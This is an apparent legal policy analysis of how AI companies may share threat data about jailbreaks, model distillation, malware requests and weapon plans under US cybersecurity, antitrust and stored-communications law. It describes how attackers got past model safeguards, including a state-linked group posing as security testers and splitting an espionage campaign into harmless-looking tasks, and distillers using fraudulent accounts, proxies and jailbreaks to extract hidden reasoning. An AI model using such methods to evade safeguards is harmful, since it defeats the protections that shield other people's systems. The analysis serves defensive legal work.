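| Query patterns from the distillation accounts | Arguable | Distillation may be only a breach of contract |
| Account names | Arguable | Recipients may not need them, and some may belong to innocent people |
| The plan for a biological weapon | Outside | The danger is not to a computer system |

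Whether an **address** counts as an indicator depends on what someone did from it. If the group used it only to collect answers for distillation, the company can share it as an indicator only if distillation counts as a threat. Other companies need to know how the group obtained the **stolen login** and what kind of account it was for, but they rarely need the password. If the group's conversations also contain logins stolen from an electricity company, the AI company can tell the electricity company which ones to reset.

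**Weight-access logs** normally record employees' routine work as well as any intruder's activity. The company should share the suspicious entries and only those routine entries that others need to understand them.

Malware clearly counts as a cyber threat indicator, even if nobody has used it yet. DHS and the Justice Department list unexecuted malware found on a manufacturer's network as something the manufacturer may share. Most of the conversation that produced the malware is probably unnecessary to share, because an electricity company can block a malicious file without reading the chat in which someone asked for it.

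The **account names** are more difficult. If the group invented a name and used the same email address at several AI companies, the address is a good candidate for an indicator, because sharing it could help the other companies find the group's accounts. If the group hijacked a real customer's account, the company should ask whether the recipient needs that customer's name. A description of how the group took over the account will usually be enough. The company should not export the full customer records for all 400 accounts, because it has a duty to remove unrelated personal information.

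The **biological weapon plan** is not a cyber threat indicator, however dangerous it is. The Act lets agencies use indicators to respond to a specific threat from a weapon of mass destruction, but that rule governs what officials may do with an indicator once they have it. It does not make other information an indicator. If the plan included breaking into a DNA supplier's computers to disable its safety checks, the company could share the part about the break-in under the Act. It would need a different legal basis to share the rest, but should not delay an urgent warning just because the 2015 Act does not cover it.

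### Is a jailbreak a method of defeating a security control?

Some jailbreaks are clearly cyber threat indicators. For example, a prompt that makes a model reveal another customer's files defeats a control that protects information on the company's own system, so category (B) covers it.

A jailbreak that makes a model write malware is less clearly a cyber threat indicator. The company's safeguard is a technical control, and one of its purposes is to prevent attacks on other people's computers. The definition of a security control refers to "an information system" and does not require that the system belong to whoever runs the control. But security specialists normally use the term for things like passwords and firewalls, which protect the system they are part of. A court could decide that a model's refusal to answer is a rule about content rather than a security control.

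The wording favours the AI company here, because a filter meant to stop malware from being written is hard to describe as anything but protection for information systems. By the same reasoning, there is a good argument that Amazon's June 2026 report about Fable 5 contained an indicator, since the jailbreak it described gave access to information useful in a cyberattack.

The argument fails for a jailbreak that only produces instructions for a biological weapon, because the safeguard it defeats protects people and no information system is under threat. But many jailbreaks work on several subjects. If the same prompt also defeats the safeguard against malware, the company can share it as a way of getting malware, and should leave out the biological examples.

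The closest thing to an official position on AI data is CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025). The agency published it that January for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. According to the playbook, the Act covers AI-related information "to the extent the information qualifies" as an indicator or a defensive measure, so the same definitions apply to AI data as to any other data.

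In the playbook's checklist, CISA requests adversarial prompts and responses that illustrate how the attack succeeded, alongside ordinary items such as IP addresses and file hashes. This suggests that CISA considers such prompts useful security information, though it does not settle whether every prompt is a cyber threat indicator. CISA also requests details about the model's architecture, its training dataset, the number of affected users and the outside systems the model could reach. These details may not all be necessary to describe an attack, so a company that fills in every line could share information that the Act does not protect.

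CISA put "AI safety topics", including risks to human life, health, property and the environment, outside the playbook's scope. The biological weapon plan would therefore fall outside the playbook as well as the Act. But the playbook and the Act do not always have the same limits. Malware used to attack a hospital's network is still an indicator under the Act, even though the attack endangers lives.

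### What could Anthropic have shared about the 2025 espionage campaign?

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign. CNAS notes that Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack with so little human involvement. Anthropic said the group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The group claimed to work for a security company doing defensive tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless to Claude.

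The campaign fits the definition of a threat well because the group acted through Anthropic's system to target other organisations' systems. Anthropic could have shared the addresses the group connected from, the attack tools, and the methods it used to enter each network. It could also have told each target about its stolen logins. DHS and the Justice Department say a victim's identity can sometimes be an indicator, but a company defending itself would usually learn more from the group's methods than from a list of other targets.

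The false story about defensive testing is the item least certain to qualify, for the same reasons as any other jailbreak. It also illustrates the "necessary" test, because other AI developers could look for the trick after reading a two-sentence description, without Anthropic sending them the conversations. If the group had reused a distinctive instruction word for word, sharing that instruction would be easier to justify, because others could search for it.

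A single prompt from this campaign would often have been poor evidence of an attack, because security firms routinely do tasks such as testing a login page. The evidence was in the sequence of tasks. Category (H) covers any combination of the other items, so a company can describe the sequence as a whole.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, while the Act was in force, and announced it on 13 November, the day after Congress revived the Act. If Anthropic shared any indicators during the lapse, between 1 October and 11 November, their protection depends on whether the later renewals apply retroactively.

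### Is distillation a threat or only a breach of contract?

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024, and Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

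The companies spread their requests across the developers' APIs, cloud providers and resellers, and switched automatically when a developer blocked one route. They used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* adds that they routed requests through central systems and automatically cleaned the data attached to the requests.

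The agencies recommended that AI companies watch for suspicious accounts, subtly change their models' answers to suspected distillers, and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. If distillation is a cybersecurity threat, signs of it can be indicators and a filter that detects it can be a defensive measure, but the Act protects neither if distillation is only a breach of contract.

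**The case for coverage** is strongest when a campaign extracts information the developer keeps secret. Some developers hide a model's full reasoning and show customers only the answer or a summary. The agencies list extraction of this reasoning among the distillers' advanced tactics. A prompt that tricks the model into revealing its hidden reasoning affects the confidentiality of information on the developer's system.

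The White House described the campaigns similarly on 23 April 2026, in a memo that CNAS (2026) identifies as National Security and Technology Memorandum 4. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House accused the distillers of jailbreaking models to "expose proprietary information". Lawfare quotes the White House's claim that they had used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection.

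Many campaigns also involve more than breaking an agreement. According to Just Security, Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories that used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. If a developer bans a company and the company returns under false names, it is reasonable to say the company has defeated an access control. The three agencies also used the phrase "unauthorized access".

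**The case against coverage** is that a distiller mostly receives answers the developer chose to send. The copied ability may be extremely valuable, but the developer was already showing it to every customer who asked. The weights stay on the server, and nobody alters the developer's data or stops its service from working.

The main loss from distillation is commercial. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, describing campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements" made by American companies. A smaller lead is a serious economic concern, but the Act does not protect against it because it is not a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

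The access may also be unauthorised only because the contract forbids it. The agencies wrote that distillers gain unauthorised access, "consequently violating" the terms of use, which leaves it unclear whether the distillers did anything wrong besides breaking those terms. The Supreme Court read similar language narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not exceeded his authorised access under the main federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database. The 2015 Act is a different statute, but a court would probably find the comparison useful.

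The Senate committee's report, which DHS and the Justice Department cite, also supports this side. It says the definition of a threat excludes authorised activities, such as heavy bandwidth use, even if they happen to cause harm. A paying customer who sends a million ordinary questions looks much like that example.

Training a model by distillation cannot by itself be a threat. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation, and objected to covert, industrial distillation. The Act does not make that distinction, but whether distillation was covert and industrial matters under its definitions.

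A campaign that uses jailbreaks to extract hidden reasoning is probably a cybersecurity threat. So is one that relies on hijacked accounts, since taking over someone's account is an attack whatever the attacker does with it. A campaign that uses false names or proxies to collect ordinary answers is a less clear case. The AI company can reasonably argue that the campaign defeated its access controls, but it will have trouble identifying what information lost its confidentiality. A customer that uses its real name, pays for its account and breaks a rule against training competing models has only breached its contract.

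The difference between consumer and business terms could produce odd results. Suppose one laboratory distils a model through the API and another does so through shared personal subscriptions. The consumer exclusion probably does not apply to the first laboratory, but it might apply to the second if it only broke the terms. A court could treat them alike by holding that neither has threatened a system. An AI company therefore gains little from proving that its terms were business terms unless it can also show an effort to harm the system or its information.

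These distinctions affect what a company should put in its report. Anthropic's figures average out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. The campaign becomes visible only when someone compares the accounts and finds the same prompts, timing or payment details. Those links are among the best candidates for indicators, along with the proxies and jailbreaks the distillers used. The distillers' individual questions are the weakest candidates because many will be ordinary requests for code or legal writing.

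### How certain can companies be?

DHS and the Justice Department have not resolved these questions. According to CNAS, they updated their guidance in November 2025, but the update does not mention AI. CNAS argues that uncertainty about the Act's reach discourages AI companies from cooperating, and gives distillation as one example of what Congress should cover explicitly.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance was somewhat more positive in his October 2026 interview with Roll Call. He said he could make "a good argument" that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, though he also wanted new ones for subjects like distillation. Daniel co-wrote the CNAS article with two others, so the two sources are not independent. His views are consistent, because a definition can be broad enough to support a good argument and still leave a company's lawyers unwilling to rely on it.

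The uncertainty is greatest for the data that only AI companies hold. A developer can report an attempted break-in to its weight server with about as much confidence as any other company reporting an intrusion. Three agencies have issued an advisory urging companies to share intelligence on distillation, but an advisory cannot make that intelligence a cyber threat indicator. The departments could reduce the uncertainty without waiting for Congress by adding jailbreaks and distillation to the worked examples in their guidance. Courts would not have to follow those examples, but companies would know how the government interprets the Act.

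## Can rival AI companies share threat data with each other?

Rival AI companies can exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures without breaking antitrust law, because § 1503(e) of the 2015 Act exempts those exchanges. The exemption does not cover agreements about how to use the information, such as a joint decision to stop serving a customer. It also does not cover warnings about dangers outside computer security, so ordinary antitrust law still applies when developers share information about biological misuse.

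### Why is sharing between competitors risky?

Antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal whatever the companies' reasons. Courts usually judge information exchanges less strictly, under a test called the rule of reason, which compares competition with and without the exchange. If the exchange seems likely to harm competition, the court also considers its benefits.

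Competitors who know each other's plans can stop competing without making an explicit deal. If three AI developers told one another what they would charge for API access next quarter, none would have much reason to cut its price. A boycott, which is an agreement not to deal with a particular customer or rival, is risky because the target may have nowhere else to go.

### Does the government's 2014 statement still stand?

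The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, issued on 10 April 2014, applied the rule of reason to threat sharing. The agencies thought companies almost always share threat data to protect networks, which counts in the companies' favour. They also noted that the data are usually very technical. A rival can't learn about prices, output or business plans from a malware signature or the IP address behind an attack, so sharing such data is unlikely to raise prices or reduce innovation.

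The agencies had reviewed only one such plan before. In October 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that serves the energy industry, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange security practices, vulnerabilities and eventually live attack data. The plan barred discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. The National Law Review's *DOJ Will Not Challenge Cyber Security Data Sharing Platform* reports that in October 2014 the department also cleared TruSTAR, a threat-sharing platform whose members promised not to use it to share prices, costs or output.

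The 2014 cybersecurity statement is still in force, although in December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the general guidelines it drew on. In a footnote to *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*, they left the statement in place and said they "stand by" its assessment. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover, and listed information and data sharing as one possibility. They were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

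An AI company can therefore rely on the FTC and DOJ policy statement's conclusion about ordinary technical data. The statement gives less guidance on sharing a jailbreak or a pattern of customer queries, because it describes the antitrust analysis as "intensely fact-driven" and the guidelines that explained how to do that analysis are no longer in effect. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that the statement gave companies no safe harbour, and Braverman's *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014) added that it left liability under privacy laws unchanged.

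### What does the 2015 Act exempt?

The following year Congress wrote much of this reassurance into law. Under § 1503(e), in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private entities do not violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators or defensive measures with each other for a cybersecurity purpose. The exemption covers the main federal antitrust statutes, the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition, and state antitrust law to the extent that it is consistent with the federal rules. Unlike the 2014 statement, the exemption also protects companies against claims by private plaintiffs.

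The exemption is wider than the liability shield in one respect, because it also covers "assistance" with preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat. If thieves break into a server holding a developer's model weights and a rival lends the developer two engineers, the exemption covers their help. But the shield covers only monitoring and sharing, so if the engineers accidentally delete a customer's files, it does not require a court to dismiss the customer's lawsuit.

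Section 1507(e), in the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, then lists conduct that the Act does not permit:

- price fixing
- dividing up a market
- monopolising a market or trying to
- boycotting
- exchanging price or cost information, customer lists, or information about "future competitive planning"

The exemption is expressly subject to this list, so putting a listed item in a threat report does not protect the exchange. A developer warning rivals about an attack on a server that holds a model due for release in March should leave out the release date. The list does not itself make anything illegal, but a company that exchanges something on it loses the exemption and has to defend the exchange under ordinary antitrust law, where it might still win.

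### Working together against the 400 accounts

In the earlier example, an AI company discovers a state-linked group using 400 accounts to write malware, distil the company's model and probe the server that stores its weights. The company wants two rival developers to help stop the group.

**Sharing a list of suspect accounts** is probably lawful, but the words "customer lists" raise some doubt because the accounts belong to customers. Congress probably meant lists that competitors could use to poach each other's customers or divide them up, since a ban on identifying any customer would make it hard to warn anyone about an attacker who had opened an account. Case law also supports sharing. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange the names of customers who were behind on their payments, where there was no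 evidence that the makers had agreed how to treat those customers.

The company should leave out each account's spending and any contract terms. It should be most careful with accounts that the group hijacked, because their real owners are customers a rival might try to win. For accounts used only for distillation, the exemption also depends on whether distillation is a cybersecurity threat, which is unsettled.

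**A joint decision to ban a customer** is much riskier. Each developer may read the list, check its own records and close whatever accounts it chooses. But if all three promise one another to close the accounts, they have agreed not to deal with someone, and the Act does not permit "boycotting". They could argue that shutting out people who write malware harms no legitimate competition. A court would probably accept that for the malware accounts, but the companies would have to make the argument without the exemption's protection, and they gain little from the promise because each can close the accounts on its own.

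The argument is weaker for the distillation accounts, because the customer behind them is a competitor. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal and said it would have been illegal even if the copying itself broke state law. Courts have since become more willing to consider justifications for a joint refusal to deal, particularly when the group lacks market power. But three leading AI developers might well have market power together, and a laboratory they all cut off could compare itself to those shops.

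**Sharing detection methods** is the safest of the three. A filter that recognises the group's malware requests is a defensive measure, so the exemption covers sending it to a rival. It also covers an explanation of how the company linked the accounts, if others need it to find the attackers. The risk returns if the developers agree on how to run their services. For example, a common cap on the number of questions a customer may ask would limit output even for customers who had done nothing wrong.

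### What have AI companies shared so far?

Most of the known sharing between leading AI developers goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff had spent the previous year working with members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections.

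The agreement covers three kinds of information, and the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption fits them unevenly:

| What members may share | Does the exemption cover it? |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data | Often, but a jailbreak that only yields biological instructions is probably outside |
| Threats, such as the people and methods behind attempts to reach or manipulate a model | Mostly yes |
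| "Capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or act on its own | Mostly no, except where the information describes a cybersecurity threat or vulnerability |

The last category, information about what an unreleased model can do, needs the most care because sharing it with rivals may protect the public but may also reveal a developer's competitive plans. The Justice Department's 2000 letter to the Electric Power Research Institute offers little guidance on such sharing, because the Department relied on the ban on discussing future products in the institute's information-sharing plan.

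The Frontier Model Forum has tried to reduce the risk by limiting what recipients may do with the information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and detecting threats, all of which must serve safety or security. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The update mentioned legal and technical arrangements for "ensuring antitrust compliance" but gave no details, so outsiders cannot judge how well the arrangements work.

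Members have also cooperated on distillation. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information that would help them detect it. The three had also described the problem separately. In Senate testimony that month, Toner (2026) cited a letter from OpenAI to a House committee and reports by Google and Anthropic. Publishing a report is less likely to look like a private deal between competitors, but it also lets distillers learn what the developer has noticed.

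The companies say they mainly need clarity. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow (*The AI Security Landscape*). The testimony did not ask for an exemption, which is unsurprising because the Forum has a policy against lobbying. The Forum's record suggests that legal uncertainty has made sharing slower and narrower without preventing it.

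Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October 2026 that some AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader antitrust exemption, to let them slow AI development together, not to share threat data. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

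In September, AI users in Florida and California filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over an alleged public agreement to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The suit describes possible harm to paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The case is a poor guide to threat sharing, because a slowdown would limit what companies sell, while sharing an attacker's address does not. But it does show how readily someone will sue when leading developers appear to act together, so a cautious lawyer may hesitate to approve a call between security teams at rival companies.

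### Would a wider exemption let large developers shut out small ones?

The strongest argument for a wider exemption is that developers need to compare some information that the Act may not cover. A distiller can spread its requests across several companies so that none sees the whole campaign. Someone planning a biological attack could likewise take a question that one model refused to another company's model. The rule of reason favors a developer that warns its rivals about either threat, but the developer could still face years of litigation and a claim for triple damages.

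The first objection to sharing is that the providers themselves decide what counts as a threat. Meserole describes adversarial distillation as industrial-scale distillation that breaks the provider's terms of service. Each provider writes its own terms, and a large developer has an interest in forbidding customers to train competing models. If the leading developers could agree to enforce those terms together, a start-up that broke one company's rules might lose access to every leading model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) recognises that authorised distillation is a cheap and useful way to build smaller models, which many small rivals want to do.

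Small developers can also lose by being left out. The Forum's agreement began with its six members, and the Forum plans to expand it first to other frontier companies. Under § 1503(f), sharing an indicator with one company does not give anyone a right to similar information, so a small developer cannot use the Act to demand the jailbreaks that its larger competitors exchange. Its models may then be easier to misuse, and customers may reasonably choose a member's safer product.

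Most antitrust experts who have commented publicly are wary of new exemptions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large companies' request for one "a ruse". Most members of a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for developers to coordinate the release of new capabilities, but wanted guidance from the agencies. One panelist noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence of a ban on competitive bidding.

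These objections are strong against joint slowdowns and joint bans, but much weaker against an exemption that only lets companies exchange warnings and decide individually how to respond. Congress could extend the present exemption to specific evidence of distillation or biological misuse, keep the rule against boycotts, and require any sharing group to admit smaller developers on fair terms. These changes would help companies detect such activity without giving the largest ones a shared blacklist.

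Developers can get some of this certainty without waiting for Congress. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. One option is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The department issued one for the electric power institute, and the Forum could submit its rules on suspect accounts and distillation. The agencies may welcome the detail, since a senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). A favourable letter would not stop a private plaintiff from suing, but it would give the companies something more specific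 to show a court than a 2014 statement about malware signatures.

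## Can an AI company give users' data to the government?

An AI company must give the US government a user's data if a valid warrant orders it to. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids the services it covers from volunteering users' data to the government, with a short list of exceptions, and courts have not settled whether it covers chatbots. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share cyber threat indicators despite that ban, but whole conversations rarely qualify as indicators.

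### What does the Stored Communications Act forbid?

The ban is in 18 U.S.C. § 2702, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*. It is stricter about the contents of messages than about account records.

| Data | To US federal, state or local government | To anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of messages | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |
| Account records | Only under an exception | Allowed |

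"Contents" means any information about the substance or meaning of a communication. That includes a summary, so a company can't avoid the ban by describing a prompt to the FBI instead of sending it. Account records include the user's name, payment details, IP addresses and login times.

Under this law alone, the rule on records would let an AI company give a suspicious customer's name to a rival developer, but the company would need an exception to give the same name to the FBI. The rule would also let the company give the name to foreign police without an exception, because the chapter's definitions in the U.S. Code (2010) limit "governmental entity" to American bodies.

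Anyone harmed by a knowing violation can sue, and a person entitled to damages receives at least $1,000. Like staff email, a model that a company runs only for its own staff is outside the ban.

### Does the ban cover chatbots?

The Act covers two types of provider. An "electronic communication service" lets users send or receive electronic communications. The Congressional Research Service (2022) gives phone companies, email providers and social media platforms as examples. A "remote computing service" offers the public computer storage or processing. When Congress passed the Act in 1986, businesses used these services for work their own computers could not handle.

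A chatbot looks a lot like a remote computing service because the company's computers process the user's prompts and the company stores the conversation. Section 2702 also protects material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent, which fairly describes a model's answer.

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) addresses the objection that someone typing to a chatbot is not communicating with anybody. Pfefferkorn replies that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications for over 20 years, although only a computer answers. Pfefferkorn also cites *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, in which Pell and Salgado (2026) argue from the law's legislative history that a prompt can be the contents of a communication without a second person.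 Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots are probably both types of provider.

Federal investigators seem to share this view. A Homeland Security agent relied on the Stored Communications Act when applying for a warrant for an OpenAI user's data. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may simply have copied the wording from a template for email warrants.

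The companies' use of the data is a bigger problem for this argument. Section 2702 protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the provider holds them "solely" to store or process them for the customer and is not authorized to access them to provide other services. Many AI companies reserve the right to train new models on consumers' chats. In 2024, a California appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover Snap and Meta because they used customers' messages for their own business purposes, a decision discussed in Lawfare. The California Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, and a state court's reading of a federal law does not bind federal courts. But if the reasoning is right, the Act might protect business accounts whose contracts forbid training but not free accounts.

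The rules for electronic communication services have no such condition, but they protect the contents of communications only in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage during transmission or storage as a backup. A saved chat history may not count as either.

On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the Act as a reason to keep a user's chats sealed in a set of lawsuits. Because OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy, the ruling does not establish that the Act can never cover a chatbot, and another company might win with a fuller argument. Still, a company that treats the question as settled is taking a risk.

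An earlier ruling is less useful because it weighed privacy against the relevance of chat logs to a copyright case, which is a separate question from what type of provider OpenAI is. In that January 2026 ruling, Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's privacy objection to producing the logs, partly because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, the National Law Review reported.

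If a chatbot is neither type of provider, § 2702 does not restrict the company. It could volunteer a conversation to the FBI, subject to its contracts, its privacy policy and any applicable state or federal privacy law. Users would also lose any protection the Act gives them against private litigants. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Act probably bars OpenAI from disclosing chats in response to a civil subpoena. A court might hesitate to exclude AI companies from the definitions entirely, because the same definitions also affect foreign intelligence surveillance and cross-border requests for data (Pervaiz 2026, *The Stored Communications Act at 40*).

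The Act probably covers at least some chatbot services. Wrongly assuming that it doesn't apply is the riskier mistake for a company, because every user whose data it disclosed could sue, whereas the opposite mistake only wastes some time finding an exception.

### Which exceptions could the company use?

In the earlier example, the state-linked group's 400 accounts held evidence of distillation, attempts to access the model's weights, malware aimed at electricity companies, and a plan for a biological weapon. Four exceptions in § 2702 could apply.

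**Consent.** An AI company can disclose a message if the sender or intended recipient consents, or if the subscriber consents when the company is providing a remote computing service. AI companies try to obtain this consent through their terms. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a user suing the company had agreed to terms and a privacy policy under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". If courts accept this argument, a company could disclose conversations from every account that attackers opened themselves. A judge might want something more specific than a general notice, so the terms should mention giving evidence of attacks to the government. If attackers hijacked an account, the company can ask the real customer for consent.

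The company could also claim to be the intended recipient of every prompt and consent on its own behalf. That argument is too broad, because customers of a remote computing service always send their data to the provider, and the ban would then protect almost nothing they sent.

**The exception for protecting the provider's rights or property** lets a company disclose both contents and records when disclosure is "necessarily incident" to that protection. It clearly fits the attack on the server holding the model weights. It may fit the distillation accounts better than the 2015 Act does, because the company is defending its own model and contracts and does not have to prove that distillation is a cybersecurity threat. But the company would have to explain why it needed to tell the government when it could have closed the accounts. The exception fits the malware accounts least well, because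 the electricity companies are the ones in danger.

**Emergencies.** A provider may give contents and records to a US government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The biological weapon plan is the most likely to qualify, especially if the user seems to have materials or a target. The malware would qualify only if an attack might soon endanger people, for example by cutting power to a hospital. Distillation would not qualify. The company may disclose only what relates to the emergency, so it cannot use one dangerous account to justify handing over data from the other 399.

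**Crimes found by accident.** A provider may give a law enforcement agency contents that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime. The company has a good argument that it found the weapon plan inadvertently if an employee came across it while investigating distillation, but that is hard to argue if a filter designed to detect weapon plans flagged it. This exception is therefore a poor fit for misuse monitoring, which is how AI companies find most of this evidence. It also has no equivalent for records, so the company could send police the plan but would need a different exception to send the user's name.

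### How does the 2015 Act change this?

Section 1503 of the 2015 Act overrides conflicting laws, so a company can share a prompt with the government if the prompt is necessary to describe an attack, even though it is also the contents of a user's message. The company can do this without consent or an emergency.

Most of a conversation will not meet that test. Suppose one of the group's chats has 80 messages. In three of them the user gets the model to write malware, and in the other 77 the user fixes a spreadsheet, translates emails and complains about a manager. The malware qualifies as an indicator, and the instructions that produced it may qualify too. The 77 other messages do not help anyone recognise or stop the attack. The user's identity usually does not help either, unless the group has used the same false name at several AI companies.

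The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice warn that the 2015 Act does not protect sharing if the company knowingly leaves in unrelated personal information. Without the Act's override, the company needs a § 2702 exception for the contents it has already sent.

A careful company can send the threat indicator with unrelated personal information removed and let investigators get a warrant for the rest. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2703(f), the government can require a provider to preserve the records for 90 days while investigators seek the warrant, so the evidence isn't lost. If the 2015 Act lapses, so does its permission to share despite other laws, and the company could then voluntarily disclose user data only under the exceptions in § 2702.

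### What do the companies' own policies allow?

OpenAI's policy on government requests is to disclose the contents of users' chats to law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". Pfefferkorn contrasts this with xAI's more ambiguous policy, which mentions subpoenas and court orders alongside warrants. Google also asks for a warrant before disclosing contents, but its policy allows it to give information to a government agency to prevent a death or serious physical harm. Anthropic's privacy policy has likewise allowed disclosures that the company considers necessary to protect someone's health or safety.

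Pfefferkorn called the number of government demands OpenAI receives "shockingly minuscule" for a company that more than a tenth of the world's population uses every week. The number of demands can grow quickly. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, which cover every phone near a crime scene, they grew to over a quarter of all US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

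Counts of government demands do not include the decisions that matter most for voluntary sharing, those in which a company's staff saw something alarming and chose whether to call the police.

### What happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar for "furtherance of violent activities". The company banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself.

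Accounts differ on who decided not to refer the case to police. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a dozen employees debated the case and decided against a referral because the case did not meet the criteria for an imminent threat. The British Columbia government alleges in a lawsuit that the review team recommended telling the RCMP and that company leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has ruled on that allegation.

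Nothing in these accounts suggests that privacy law stopped OpenAI. The company could have given the RCMP the user's name and account records, because § 2702 does not restrict giving records to foreign police. Sharing the conversations would have been harder, because the emergency exception covers only American government bodies, but OpenAI could have gone to the FBI if it believed there was an emergency. The exception requires a good-faith belief that the emergency calls for disclosure without delay, which gives a company more discretion than a rule requiring the danger itself to be imminent.

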